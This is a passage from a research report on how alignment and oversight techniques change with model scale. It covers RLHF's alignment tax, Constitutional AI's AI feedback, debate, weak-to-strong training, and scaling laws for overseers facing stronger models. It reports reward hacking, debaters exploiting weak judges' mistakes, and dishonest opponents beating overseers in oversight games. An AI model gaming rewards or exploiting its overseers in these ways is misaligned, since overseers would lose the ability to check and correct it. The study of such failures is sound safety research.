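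Other experiments at 8B show that changing a setting can reverse the sign of an effect even when model size is fixed. One method generates answers in several ways and keeps the one a ranking model prefers. It reduced reward hacking when the model wrote one candidate answer, increased it with two or four, and reduced it again with eight or sixteen. The starting model also matters. Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on the 8B base model but barely changed it (−0.2 points) on the instruction-tuned version.

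### Separating a scale effect from a tuning effect

A small invented example shows how much damage tuning at one size can do. Suppose a technique adds 6 points at every scale when a researcher uses the best settings for that size. Suppose also that the best settings shift steadily with scale, and that using settings meant for a model ten times larger or smaller costs 8 points, while a hundredfold mismatch costs 32. The measured effect, in points, is then:

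| Size | Tuned at every size | Tuned only at 1B | Tuned only at 10B | Tuned only at 100B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | +6 | +6 | −2 | −26 |
| 10B | +6 | −2 | +6 | −2 |
| 100B | +6 | −26 | −2 | +6 |

A researcher who tunes at 1B will report that the technique stops helping at about 7B. One who tunes at 100B will report that it starts to help at about 14B, and one who tunes at 10B will report that it helps only between 1.4B and 73B. All of these thresholds come from the tuning, because the technique itself always helps by the same amount.

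To separate the effect of scale from the effect of tuning, a researcher can tune a recipe at each of two sizes and then run both recipes at both sizes. Comparing the sizes, each under its own best recipe, gives the scale effect, which is zero in the table's example (+6 at 10B and +6 at 100B). Comparing the two recipes at one size gives the tuning effect, which is 8 points. For inoculation midtraining, a researcher would repeat the search for the best amount of data at 30B and 550B. For consistency training, they would train the 8B and 70B models with the same learning rate and number of passes, and then with the best settings for each.

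If researchers tune at every size, they can fit the crossover to the best recipe known at each one. Let $S_T(N,r)$ be the score at scale $N$ with the technique under recipe $r$, and $S_B(N)$ the baseline score. The effect under the best recipe is

$$\Delta_{\text{best}}(N) = \max_r S_T(N,r) - S_B(N).$$

A technique's effect under the best training recipe is at least as large as its effect under any single recipe. If it helps a model of some size under one recipe, it helps that model under the best recipe too. So if the published threshold at which a technique starts to help is 22B, the threshold under the best recipe is at most 22B for the same model family and test. For a technique that stops helping at some size, the published size is a lower limit on the threshold under the best recipe.

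The argument requires a fixed baseline. If someone also finds a better way to train or prompt the baseline, the threshold can rise again, so the baseline deserves as much tuning as the technique. With inoculation midtraining, for example, a better alternative removes the benefit.

Choosing the best of several settings also overstates the result, because the best score is partly due to luck. If nine settings are equally good and each measurement has an error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best one will look about 4.5 points better than it really is. This bias inflates the score at every model size where the settings were tuned, so tuning at only one size gives that size an unfair advantage. Retraining with the chosen setting and a new seed, and reporting only the new score, removes the bias.

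The tuned result at 120B is much too large to be due to chance. O'Brien and colleagues trained two models with the same 300-million-token setting but different samples of documents, and the models gave dangerous advice at rates of 21% and 26%. That 5-point gap is a rough measure of the noise, and the technique lowered the rate by about 25 points. The noise matters more when comparing 300 million tokens with the neighbouring amounts.

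### What tuning at every size costs

The obvious objection is that all this tuning uses up the money that small models were supposed to save. Each complete run at 120B took O'Brien and colleagues about 690 hours of GPU time on NVIDIA's GH200 chips. If the cost grows in proportion to the number of parameters, searching nine settings at each size would take roughly:

| Size | One run (GPU-hours) | Nine settings (GPU-hours) |
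|---|---|---|
| 30B | 170 | 1,600 |
| 120B | 690 | 6,200 |
| 550B | 3,200 | 28,500 |

Almost four-fifths of the total goes on the largest model. A laboratory that can search nine settings at 550B can measure whether the technique helps there and doesn't need a forecast. Leaving the largest model untuned is the obvious way to reduce the total, but a badly chosen setting there can move the forecast a lot, because the estimated crossover depends on that model more than on most of the others.

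As a compromise, a researcher can tune thoroughly on small models, where tuning takes little compute, then plot the best setting against size, extend the trend, and use the predicted setting for one or two runs on the largest model. Lourie and colleagues found that far fewer settings brought a small model close to its best loss than a large one. If this holds for alignment techniques, small models also need tuning the most. In pretraining, methods such as muP already let developers choose a learning rate on a small model and carry it over to a larger one. These methods don't determine how many synthetic documents or task types a model needs, and no comparable rule seems to exist for that. Extending the trend in the best setting also carries all the risks of extrapolation described earlier.

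A harder objection is that a forecast based on "the best recipe known" is difficult to refute. If the technique fails at the predicted size, its supporters can say that nobody tuned it properly. Fixing the tuning effort before any large run avoids most of this problem. The forecaster can state which hyperparameters researchers may vary, how many settings they will try at each size, and how they will choose the best one, and can allow the baseline the same amount of tuning. The forecast is then about what the technique will achieve with that much tuning, so a failure counts against it.

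When even that is too expensive, a researcher can still report at which sizes the settings were tuned and at which they were copied. For example, Africa and Mani's appendix lists the learning rate and number of passes for each size, which shows that scale and recipe changed together. They also advise testing the model after consistency training, at the scale where developers will use it. This measures the effect directly, without assuming that a threshold carries over from a smaller model with a different recipe.

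## Two forecasts that came true: human feedback and AI feedback

In 2021 and 2022, researchers at Anthropic made two forecasts about how training with feedback would change with model size. They expected reinforcement learning on human preferences to work better in larger models, and they expected large language models to judge answers about as well as preference models trained on human labels. Later results support both forecasts, but the first included no model size, and the second included a size but not the expected accuracy of the judgements.

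### What the 2021 experiments predicted

Askell and colleagues began with the sample dialogue described in the first section. Two of them had written it quickly, before building their own tests, so they could not have tuned it to those tests. In the main test, the model had to choose the more helpful, honest or harmless reply from each of about 200 pairs. The dialogue raised scores and made them rise faster with model size.

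On coding, the dialogue hurt small models but helped the 13B and 52B ones. The next smaller model has 2.7B parameters, so the crossover probably lies between 2.7B and 13B.

Whether there was a crossover on toxic language depended on the measure. The researchers had each model continue 1,000 sentence openings, half of them toxic, and scored the results with an automatic detector. Without the dialogue, average toxicity rose steadily with model size. The dialogue lowered the average, and for toxic openings the reduction became much larger from about 12B. When the researchers scored only the worst of 25 continuations of each toxic opening, the dialogue made small models more toxic and large ones less toxic, so the crossover appeared only on this worst-case measure.

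The forecast about reinforcement learning came from a different experiment, which compared preference models with imitation of good examples. On ranked data, such as summaries ordered from worst to best, preference models did much better than imitation and often improved faster with size. Askell and colleagues say they measured these trends partly to set expectations for reinforcement learning. They argue that a model that can't recognise a good answer will struggle to learn to produce one. They expected reinforcement learning results to improve "roughly in proportion with preference modeling capabilities".

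That forecast, made before the experiment, gives a direction and a rough rate but no crossover scale. It covers how well the training would work, but not its alignment tax. They warned that a prompt's small alignment tax didn't mean stronger interventions would also have a small one.

They did report a model size for one of their results on preference models. They trained some of these models on public ratings from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia edits, then on a small set of examples for the final task. With 500 pairs of examples, the extra stage clearly helped models above roughly 1B parameters but did not seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, it helped large models less.

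### The tax and the bonus in 2022

The following year, Bai and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train language models with the same specifications and the same seven sizes. They compared each model before and after this training on seven tests of knowledge, common sense, trivia and story completion. They ran each test zero-shot, with only the question in the prompt, and few-shot, with a few solved examples added.

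In zero-shot tests, the training lowered the average score of small models, an effect the paper calls a severe tax, and raised the averages of the 13B and 52B models. The large models gained on every test except TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. In few-shot tests, the 13B and 52B models scored about the same with and without the training.

The researchers put the end of the tax at "about 10B" parameters, but they had no model of that size. The measurements only place the crossover between 2.7B and 13B, a nearly fivefold range. Where a straight line against the logarithm of size would cross zero depends on how large the loss at 2.7B is compared with the gain at 13B:

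| Loss at 2.7B compared with gain at 13B | Estimated crossover |
|---|---|
| Half as large | 4.6B |
| Equal | 5.9B |
| Twice as large | 7.7B |
| Five times as large | 10B |

A crossover at 10B therefore implies that the remaining tax at 2.7B was about five times the bonus at 13B. Without that assumption, 6B is a reasonable central estimate. Askell and colleagues trained every model size on the same 400 billion tokens, so by their figures the range from 2.7B to 13B corresponds to $6.5\times10^{21}$ to $3.0\times10^{22}$ FLOPs of pretraining.

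The question format may also have affected the crossover. Bai and colleagues listed the answer options in multiple-choice questions, which tends to raise the scores of large models and lower those of small ones. They point out that this makes the rise in some curves misleadingly sudden. If the format affects trained and untrained models by different amounts, changing it would move the crossover.

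The few-shot result helps explain the bonus. Solved examples in the prompt show a model what sort of answer the test expects, and training with human feedback probably teaches something similar. A large model benefits from the training when it has no examples, but gains nothing more from it when it already has them. The bonus at 13B and 52B is therefore probably better access to skills the model already had. It also depends on the baseline, since the effect on large models is about zero when the comparison is a model without the feedback training but with examples in its prompt.

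Coding showed the same pattern with less certainty. Bai and colleagues took models already specialised in Python and trained them with human feedback on ordinary conversations, which contained little code. Small models got worse at writing functions and large ones got better. They left out the 3B code model because its training was unstable, which leaves a 16-fold gap between the 810M and 13B models. Human-feedback training also did slightly worse than putting a couple of coding examples in the original code model's prompt.

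### How good a forecast it was

The forecast direction was correct. Preference model accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size. Reinforcement learning also made language models much more helpful and harmless, with larger gains than increasing size alone. It improved large models' results on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods, and the improvement grew with size.

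Larger preference models were also better at handling conflicting goals. Answers that help a person with bad intentions are often harmful, so training a preference model on both helpfulness and harmlessness somewhat reduces its accuracy on each. When Bai and colleagues multiplied the weight on harmlessness by ten, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the 13M preference model but only 1.5% for the 52B one.

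The proportional part of the forecast held up less well. If a preference model's scores were reliable, they would predict how often people prefer the trained model to the original. At 52B, people judged the trained models to be much better, but not by the amount the scores predicted. This is because reinforcement learning pushes a model towards answers with very high scores, which are rare in the preference model's training data, so its scores are least reliable there. In one check, the researchers trained two preference models on separate halves of the data, then used one to train the language model and the other to score it. The two preference models' scores agreed well for about 150,000 training samples and then diverged.

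Nobody forecast the crossover. Bai and colleagues found it by training models on both sides of it. In hindsight, the sample dialogue offered a clue, since its effect on coding also changed sign between 2.7B and 13B. But seven model sizes have only six gaps between them, so two unrelated crossovers would fall in the same gap about one time in six. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the gap were narrower.

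The test was otherwise fair, because the expectation came before the result and the model sizes and the company stayed the same. But because the sizes and company didn't change, the success shows only that results from one model family carried over to a new technique in that family. The mismatch described in the first section, between small models and feedback collected with 52B models, may also account for part of the tax.

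### Reducing the tax by averaging two models

Developers have since found cheaper ways to shrink the tax than training a larger model. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* studied the tax in OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model below the 2022 crossover. The researchers tuned the model on conversations, then applied a simple form of feedback training in repeated rounds. In each round, the model writes several replies to each prompt, a preference model picks the best one, and the model trains on those replies.

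Reading comprehension and French-to-English translation got steadily worse as this training went on. Common sense improved at first and then declined, so on common sense the same 3B model would show a bonus after a short round of training and a smaller bonus, or a tax, after a long one.

The researchers then compared ways of keeping the old skills. These included stopping early, penalising large changes to the parameters, and training the model to stay close to its earlier answers. The method that gave the best compromise was also one of the simplest. It takes the parameters from before the feedback training, $\theta_0$, and after it, $\theta$, and mixes them:

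$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta.$$

A developer can try many values of $\alpha$ without further training. An improved version splits the network's layers into three groups, each with its own $\alpha$. Mixing only the earliest layers improved both the preference model's score and the other skills. The researchers suggest this is because both kinds of task use the basic features that early layers represent, such as the meanings of words.

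They also applied the improved version to two finished 7B chat models. The win rate is how often GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the model's answers on a standard set of instructions:

| Model | Win rate | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.1% → 9.3% | 37.5 → 38.9 | 66.3 → 66.6 | 36.6 → 37.2 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% → 11.5% | 41.2 → 42.5 | 66.3 → 66.4 | 38.1 → 38.7 |

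Every number rose, but most by about a point or less. The comparison is with the fully trained model, not with the model before feedback training, so it doesn't show how much of the tax is left. The researchers say some of it remains.

A small recovery can move a crossover a long way when the effect grows slowly with scale. In the earlier four-model example, the effect rises 3.4 points with each tenfold increase in size and crosses zero at 51B. If averaging recovered one point at every size, the crossover would fall to about 26B. No one appears to have measured this shift, which would require averaging models on both sides of the crossover.

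Recent studies on size and forgetting, described in the first section, had mixed results, which makes it hard to treat 10B as a general threshold. Training can still harm very small models, though, as it did Canale's 0.6B model. The 10B figure from 2022 is best read as a result for one model family and one training method, especially since other thresholds have changed with the training method.

### The forecast in *Constitutional AI*

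In December 2022, a team that included many of the same people made a more specific forecast. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted to replace human labels of harmful answers with labels from a language model. The "constitution" is a list of short written principles, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful response. The method has two stages:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers prompts designed to provoke harm. It criticises its own answer according to a principle drawn at random, rewrites the answer, and repeats this several times. A fresh model then trains on the rewritten answers.
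2. This new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. Another model, the feedback model, reads a principle and picks the better answer. These choices train a preference model, which then guides reinforcement learning as in ordinary training with human feedback.

The team used 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so AI feedback replaced only part of the human labelling.

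The plan depends on language models being good judges. The team tested this with 438 pairs of answers, each with one better than the other. Of these, 221 came from their 2021 work. Models could now get well over 90% of those right, which left little room to distinguish between good judges, so the team wrote 217 harder pairs, mostly about subtle harms.

Two kinds of judge, each at a range of sizes, evaluated the 438 pairs. One was a preference model trained on several hundred thousand human comparisons. The other was a language model that had not been trained on human labels for harm and answered each pair as a multiple-choice question. The language models improved with size but stayed behind the preference models. Reasoning step by step before answering helped the larger ones significantly, and averaging five such attempts helped a little more. The forecast appears in the chart's caption: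 the trends suggest that "models larger than 52B will be competitive with human feedback-trained ...".

This forecast is more explicit than the 2021 expectation because it includes a size, a test and a baseline. It came from extending a visible trend beyond the largest model, which is the method this report describes, but without a fitted curve or an interval. It doesn't define "competitive" numerically or specify how much larger than 52B a model has to be. If a 70B model had fallen short, a defender could have argued that a 200B model might still succeed.

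The test is too short to distinguish judges of similar accuracy. If a judge gets 85% of the 438 pairs right, the standard error is 1.7 points. Two such judges with independent errors would have to differ by about 4.7 points for the difference to be clear, so a language model four points behind the preference model could pass as competitive. Scoring both judges on the same pairs makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but a longer test would help more.

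One step of the method, self-criticism, became less useful as models grew. Bai and colleagues tried skipping it and asking for a rewritten answer directly. Including the criticism made small models' answers less harmful but made almost no difference for large models. A researcher who tested only small models would wrongly conclude that the step is also important for large ones.

### AI feedback against human feedback

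The *Constitutional AI* experiments showed that AI feedback was already useful at 52B parameters, the largest size tested, but they couldn't test a forecast about larger models. Crowdworkers talked to pairs of models and chose the better reply at each turn, in about 18,000 comparisons. At a given level of helpfulness, they judged the 52B models trained with AI feedback less harmful than those trained with human feedback.

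The comparison favoured AI feedback in one way, because the team told the crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained an objection over answers that simply refused. The older human labels came from a period when crowdworkers tended to reward evasive answers, so models trained on those labels scored lower for evasiveness they had learned from them. Part of AI feedback's advantage therefore comes from a change in the definition of a good answer. Still, a practical advantage of AI feedback is that researchers can change this definition by editing a sentence, without collecting new labels.

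An AI judge can evidently be useful before it is as accurate as a preference model trained on human labels, probably because a preference model trained on many thousands of the judge's noisy choices averages out some of the errors. The scale at which AI feedback produces as good a model as human feedback can therefore be smaller than the scale at which AI judges match the accuracy of human-trained preference models.

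The best-known independent test came from Google a year later. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, trained the same small model in two ways, with labels from people and with labels from PaLM 2, a Google language model. People compared the results with the model before either kind of training:

| Task | AI feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
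| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Replies rated harmless (64% before training) | 88% | 76% |

In a direct comparison of summaries, people chose each method's output half the time. This is good evidence that human and AI feedback are about equally effective, and it comes from a different company that used a different model family and recipe.

The same study also measured how often the AI judge agreed with human preferences on summaries. Agreement rose from 63% for the smallest version of PaLM 2 to 74% for an intermediate version and 78% for the largest, so the trend with size held in a second model family. Google hasn't published the parameter counts, so people outside the company can't tell where 52B would fall among these sizes.

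Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested the judges on their own in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on which of two answers was better 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. They also found that the order of the answers can sway AI judges and that these judges tend to favour longer answers.

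Agreement with people is a lower standard than it may seem, because people often disagree with each other. In the human-feedback study of 2022, Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. On the original 221 pairs, people averaged 75% while the best preference model reached 86%. Human judgement also becomes less informative as models improve. In the 2021 study, contractors' ratings rose steadily from the 197M model to the 13B model but barely changed at 52B. Askell and colleagues attributed this to the contractors' limited training and their incentive to work fast, rather than to the two largest models being equally capable. A judge that only matches such labels may miss the same errors as people.

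Both 2023 studies support the direction of the forecast, but neither tests it as stated. A direct test would need a model above 52B from the same family, the 438 pairs, and a preference model trained on the same human labels. The forecast was therefore right in substance and confirmed under new recipes, but the 52B figure remains unverified. That figure may also have been too high for later models, since safety researchers were using much smaller AI judges by 2026. Ehghaghi and colleagues, for example, used an 8B judge to decide which attacks had succeeded, although a judge's widespread use doesn't show that it is as accurate as a person.

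## Forecast gains that have not clearly appeared: debate and weak supervision

In Anthropic's experiments with human and AI feedback, the judges could tell better answers from worse ones. Judging gets harder when the model is more capable than the judge, a problem researchers call scalable oversight. Two proposed solutions are to have AI systems debate in front of the judge and to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. Supporters of both have reasons to expect larger gains as models grow, but the evidence is mixed.

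### Why stronger debaters should help

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018), arguing that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. If so, a judge who can't solve a problem can still reject a false answer once an able opponent points out the flaw.

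The theoretical support for debate comes from complexity theory, as Arnesen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only a short calculation can correctly answer any question in PSPACE, a class that includes problems that need only modest memory but may take an astronomically long time to solve. Real debaters don't play perfectly, so the argument suggests that judges should become more accurate as debaters improve, but it doesn't predict the model size at which this would happen or how large the gain would be.

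In 2020, Barnes and Christiano pointed out that debate can fail when a dishonest debater builds a long argument from many small steps. Both debaters may know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither can say which step contains the mistake, so the honest one has no short rebuttal. If stronger debaters get better at building such arguments, debate could help less as models grow.

### Hidden passages and visible problems

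The early experiments used QuALITY, a set of hard questions about long passages of text. In two 2022 studies, Parrish and colleagues found that neither one nor two turns of debate improved the accuracy of human judges. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used the same questions and found that debate did help. They attribute the difference to longer debates, judges who could question the debaters, and a larger gap in knowledge between debaters and judges, because their judges could not read the passage at all.

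Most later studies compare debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge decides whether to believe it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had AI debaters argue before judges who could not see the passage being discussed. They varied the debaters' strength by changing the model, picking the best of several arguments, and having the model criticise and improve its own arguments. Both human and AI judges became more accurate as the debaters got stronger. Human judges were also more accurate with debate than with consultancy, where they struggled when the consultant argued for the wrong answer.

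This result is the clearest support for the 2018 expectation, but part of the gain probably comes from debaters showing the judge evidence that the judge couldn't otherwise see. The gain shrinks when the judge can also read the passage.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and reasoning about images. On tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer alone. They measured debater strength with Elo ratings, which are used in chess and rise as a player wins. When the judge depended on the debaters for information, stronger debaters made the judge slightly more accurate. On the other tasks, the debaters' ratings and the judges' accuracy hardly varied.

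### Debater strength and judge strength

The judge's ability seems to matter at least as much as the debaters' ability. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) paired many models as debaters and judges on TruthfulQA. More capable judges were right more often, but more capable debaters made almost no difference. Results on QuALITY and a logic test were similar, and on a set of yes-or-no questions neither side's ability made much difference. Khan and colleagues also found that stronger judges were more accurate at every level of debater strength.

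A weak judge may need a format other than debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests a protocol in which two AI consultants work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. It beat debate by 6.3% with the weakest of three judges and lost to it by 3.7% and 2.8% with the stronger two. Cooperation therefore lost its advantage over debate with the stronger judges, at least for the one pair of consultants behind these figures.

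Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, report the widest recent comparison of judges. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated each pair, one for each side. Judges chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards. These are the results for AI judges without any planted beliefs:

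| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% | No |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% | No |

The 4B judge ended up no better than guessing, and the two other small judges, of 7B and 8B, also lost accuracy. The larger models show no clear trend. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 started at the same accuracy, but one improved and the other got worse.

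Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, while the accuracy of those who heard a consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%. By design, about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. The debate gain is statistically significant but weaker than it looks. The judges started below chance, so random guessing after the debate would have raised their accuracy to about 50%. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which is too small for 57.6% to be clearly better than guessing. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, which is stronger evidence. The same voting method didn't significantly help the AI judges.

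### When the critic knows more than the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) proposes a condition for when debate helps. The study uses programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 visual puzzles, whose answers a program can check. A proposer writes a solution and argues for it. A critic, which is the same model in a separate role, then says whether it agrees. A weaker judge reads the exchange and decides whether the solution is correct. The consultancy baseline has no critic.

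They scored judges with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often the judge did its own checking in the verdicts it got right:

| Task | Debater | Judge | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checks for itself: consultancy → debate |
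|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |

The gains in the first, fourth and fifth rows are significant. The debaters in the first two rows are almost the same size, but only one pair benefited, so the debater's parameter count doesn't predict the result. Elasky and colleagues found a better predictor, the gap between how well the critic classifies solutions and how well the judge does when it sees only the solution. This gap was close to zero in the two pairs that didn't benefit. The judge also has to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them, and the judges in those two pairs checked much less once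 a critic had spoken.

The gains came mostly from rejecting wrong solutions, which judges approved 7 to 10 points less often with debate. In training, rewarding a wrong solution reinforces bad reasoning. Further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit, so a single critique works as well with less compute. The size of the gain is less certain than its direction, since the first row's 14.0 points fell to 7.3 with a simpler judge prompt.

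In the pairs that benefited, judges who saw the critic's view scored within 3 points of the critic. A developer could therefore get similar labels by taking the critic's verdict directly, as long as the critic is honest. Debate is meant for cases where the critic may be dishonest, but in this study the critics always gave their own opinion and never had to defend an answer they thought was wrong. The study has only five pairs, and the three that benefited were the most capable, so the condition is still only a promising hypothesis.

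These experiments use finished models, but training debaters to win may matter more, since the 2018 argument assumes expert play. Arnesen and colleagues found that training models against copies of themselves improved judges' accuracy. Carro and colleagues describe two training studies from 2026. In one, by Wells and colleagues, training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. In the other, Kenton and colleagues found that debate training reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary AI feedback.

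No one appears to have identified a model scale at which debate starts to outperform a judge working alone. Doing so would require testing one debate format with debaters of several sizes from one model family. Existing studies show gains when the judge can't see the passage, and on some code and puzzle tasks when the critic is better than the judge.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

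Weak-to-strong training leaves the judge as it is and relies on the strong model to learn more than its teacher knows. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the standard experiment at OpenAI. They trained a small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a large model on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels, which gives the ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

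$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}.$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling is 84%, the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student only matches its teacher, and 1 means it reaches the ceiling despite training on weak labels.

Even when PGR stays constant, students can fall further short of their ceilings as they get larger. If the teacher stays at 60% and PGR is 0.5, a student with a ceiling of 70% falls 5 points short of it, while a larger student with a ceiling of 90% falls 15 points short.

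Burns and colleagues used models in the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude in training compute. When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models. Results were much worse on reward modelling, the task of predicting which responses people prefer. They conclude that ordinary training with human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. Their best method on chess puzzles was bootstrapping, in which the weak model teaches a slightly stronger one, which teaches the next, up to the largest.

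On language tasks, the best method was a confidence loss, and it raised the share recovered to nearly 80%. The student trains partly on the teacher's labels and partly on its own current answers, rounded to a firm yes or no:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat f).$$

Here $f$ is the student's prediction, $f_w$ is the teacher's label, $\hat f$ is the student's rounded answer, and CE is the usual penalty for a prediction that doesn't match its target. The second term makes it easier for the student to keep its own answer when that differs from the teacher's label. This should help only if the student's answer is often better, so a benefit could plausibly appear with scale.

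EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested this with open models, using a 0.5B teacher and an 8B student. The student beat its teacher on all 21 language datasets that could show a difference. Adding the confidence loss improved results on 16 of the 21, but the average improvement was not significant ($p = 0.135$). EleutherAI's researchers had expected a small effect because Burns and colleagues also found little benefit at about this scale. Assuming that training compute grows as the square of model size, they estimated that their student was trained with about 260 times as much compute as its teacher, whereas the OpenAI models differed by up to ten million times.

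The confidence loss is the best example in this field of a technique that starts to help at larger scale. It helped on language tasks with large models, but not on chess or with smaller models. The scale at which it starts to help depends on the sizes of both the teacher and the student. For another method, *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports that a 7B student improved more with a 7B teacher than with a 1.5B one, and that the improvement from 3B to 7B was larger than from 1.5B to 3B. In that comparison, which included no model larger than 7B, gains were larger with a larger student but smaller with a wider size gap between teacher and student.

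### From small open models to a production model

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, also tested directly whether the success of weak-to-strong training on small models carries over. It had nine AI agents try to raise the PGR for a 0.5B teacher and a 4B student. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23 on a dataset of chat preferences. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

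The results transferred unevenly even between small tests. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse.

Wen and colleagues then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates when the weak teacher is likely to be wrong and corrects its labels using the strong model's own preferences. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The untrained model's preferences between two answers were too faint to correct the labels. The researchers suspect this was because they asked for those preferences too simply, with a single-token choice between A and B.

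Anthropic's summary calls the method tried in production the most effective one, but the technical post calls it one of the best and lists its PGR as 0.78, not 0.97. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts for scoring, so the small-model figures may partly reflect tuning to one test. Either problem could make the gain on small models a poor guide to the gain in production. Testing one method with one way of scoring isn't enough to show that the whole approach fails at scale.

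Another method did better in production. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning a model on labels it generated itself, with no teacher. On Llama 3 models of 8B and 70B, this matched training on correct labels and beat training on crowdworkers' labels. The researchers then used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with production-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding.

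Wen and colleagues had included a version of unsupervised elicitation among the four earlier methods, none of which recovered more than 23% of the gap on chat with a 4B student. A crossover would produce poor results at 4B and good results on much larger models. But the two studies used different versions of the method and different tests, so the comparison is only a reason to run the experiment on several sizes of one model family.

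### Success measured against the capability gap

The earlier forecasts put model size, compute or capability on the horizontal axis. But oversight involves two models, and a 70B overseer may oversee a 7B model well and a 700B model badly. Engels and colleagues therefore measure the difference in capability between the two.

They treat oversight as a game that either the overseer or the other model wins. Each model gets a rating for each role, and the overseer's chance of winning is

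$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}},$$

where $E_G$ is the overseer's rating in the game and $E_H$ is its opponent's. Equal ratings give 50%, and an opponent 400 points ahead leaves the overseer about a 9% chance.

The next step is to predict these game ratings from a model's general ability $g$, for which they use ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two chatbots. Their curve has a flat part where a model is too weak to play, a straight rise, and another flat part where further ability makes no difference:

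$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + m\,(g - g_1) & g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & g \ge g_2. \end{cases}$$

The lower flat part resembles the floor in test scores. On the rising part, let the overseer have ability $g$ and its opponent $g + \Delta$. The difference in their game ratings is then

$$E_H - E_G = c + m_H\Delta + (m_H - m_G)\,g,$$

where $m_G$ and $m_H$ are the slopes for the overseer and the opponent, and $c$ is a constant for the game. If the slopes are equal, the last term vanishes and only the gap $\Delta$ matters. If they differ, growth matters too, even at a fixed gap. Suppose $c = -100$ and $m_H = 0.5$. The overseer wins half the time at a gap of 200 points when $g = 0$. After both models gain 500 points of general ability, the break-even gap is 300 if $m_G$ is 0.6, but only 100 if $m_G$ is 0.4.

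Engels and colleagues fitted these lines to four games and estimated the overseer's success at a gap of 400 points:

| Game | Overseer's task | Slopes | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true answer | Judge rises, debaters flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden traitor among the players | Both rise, overseer faster | 13.5% |
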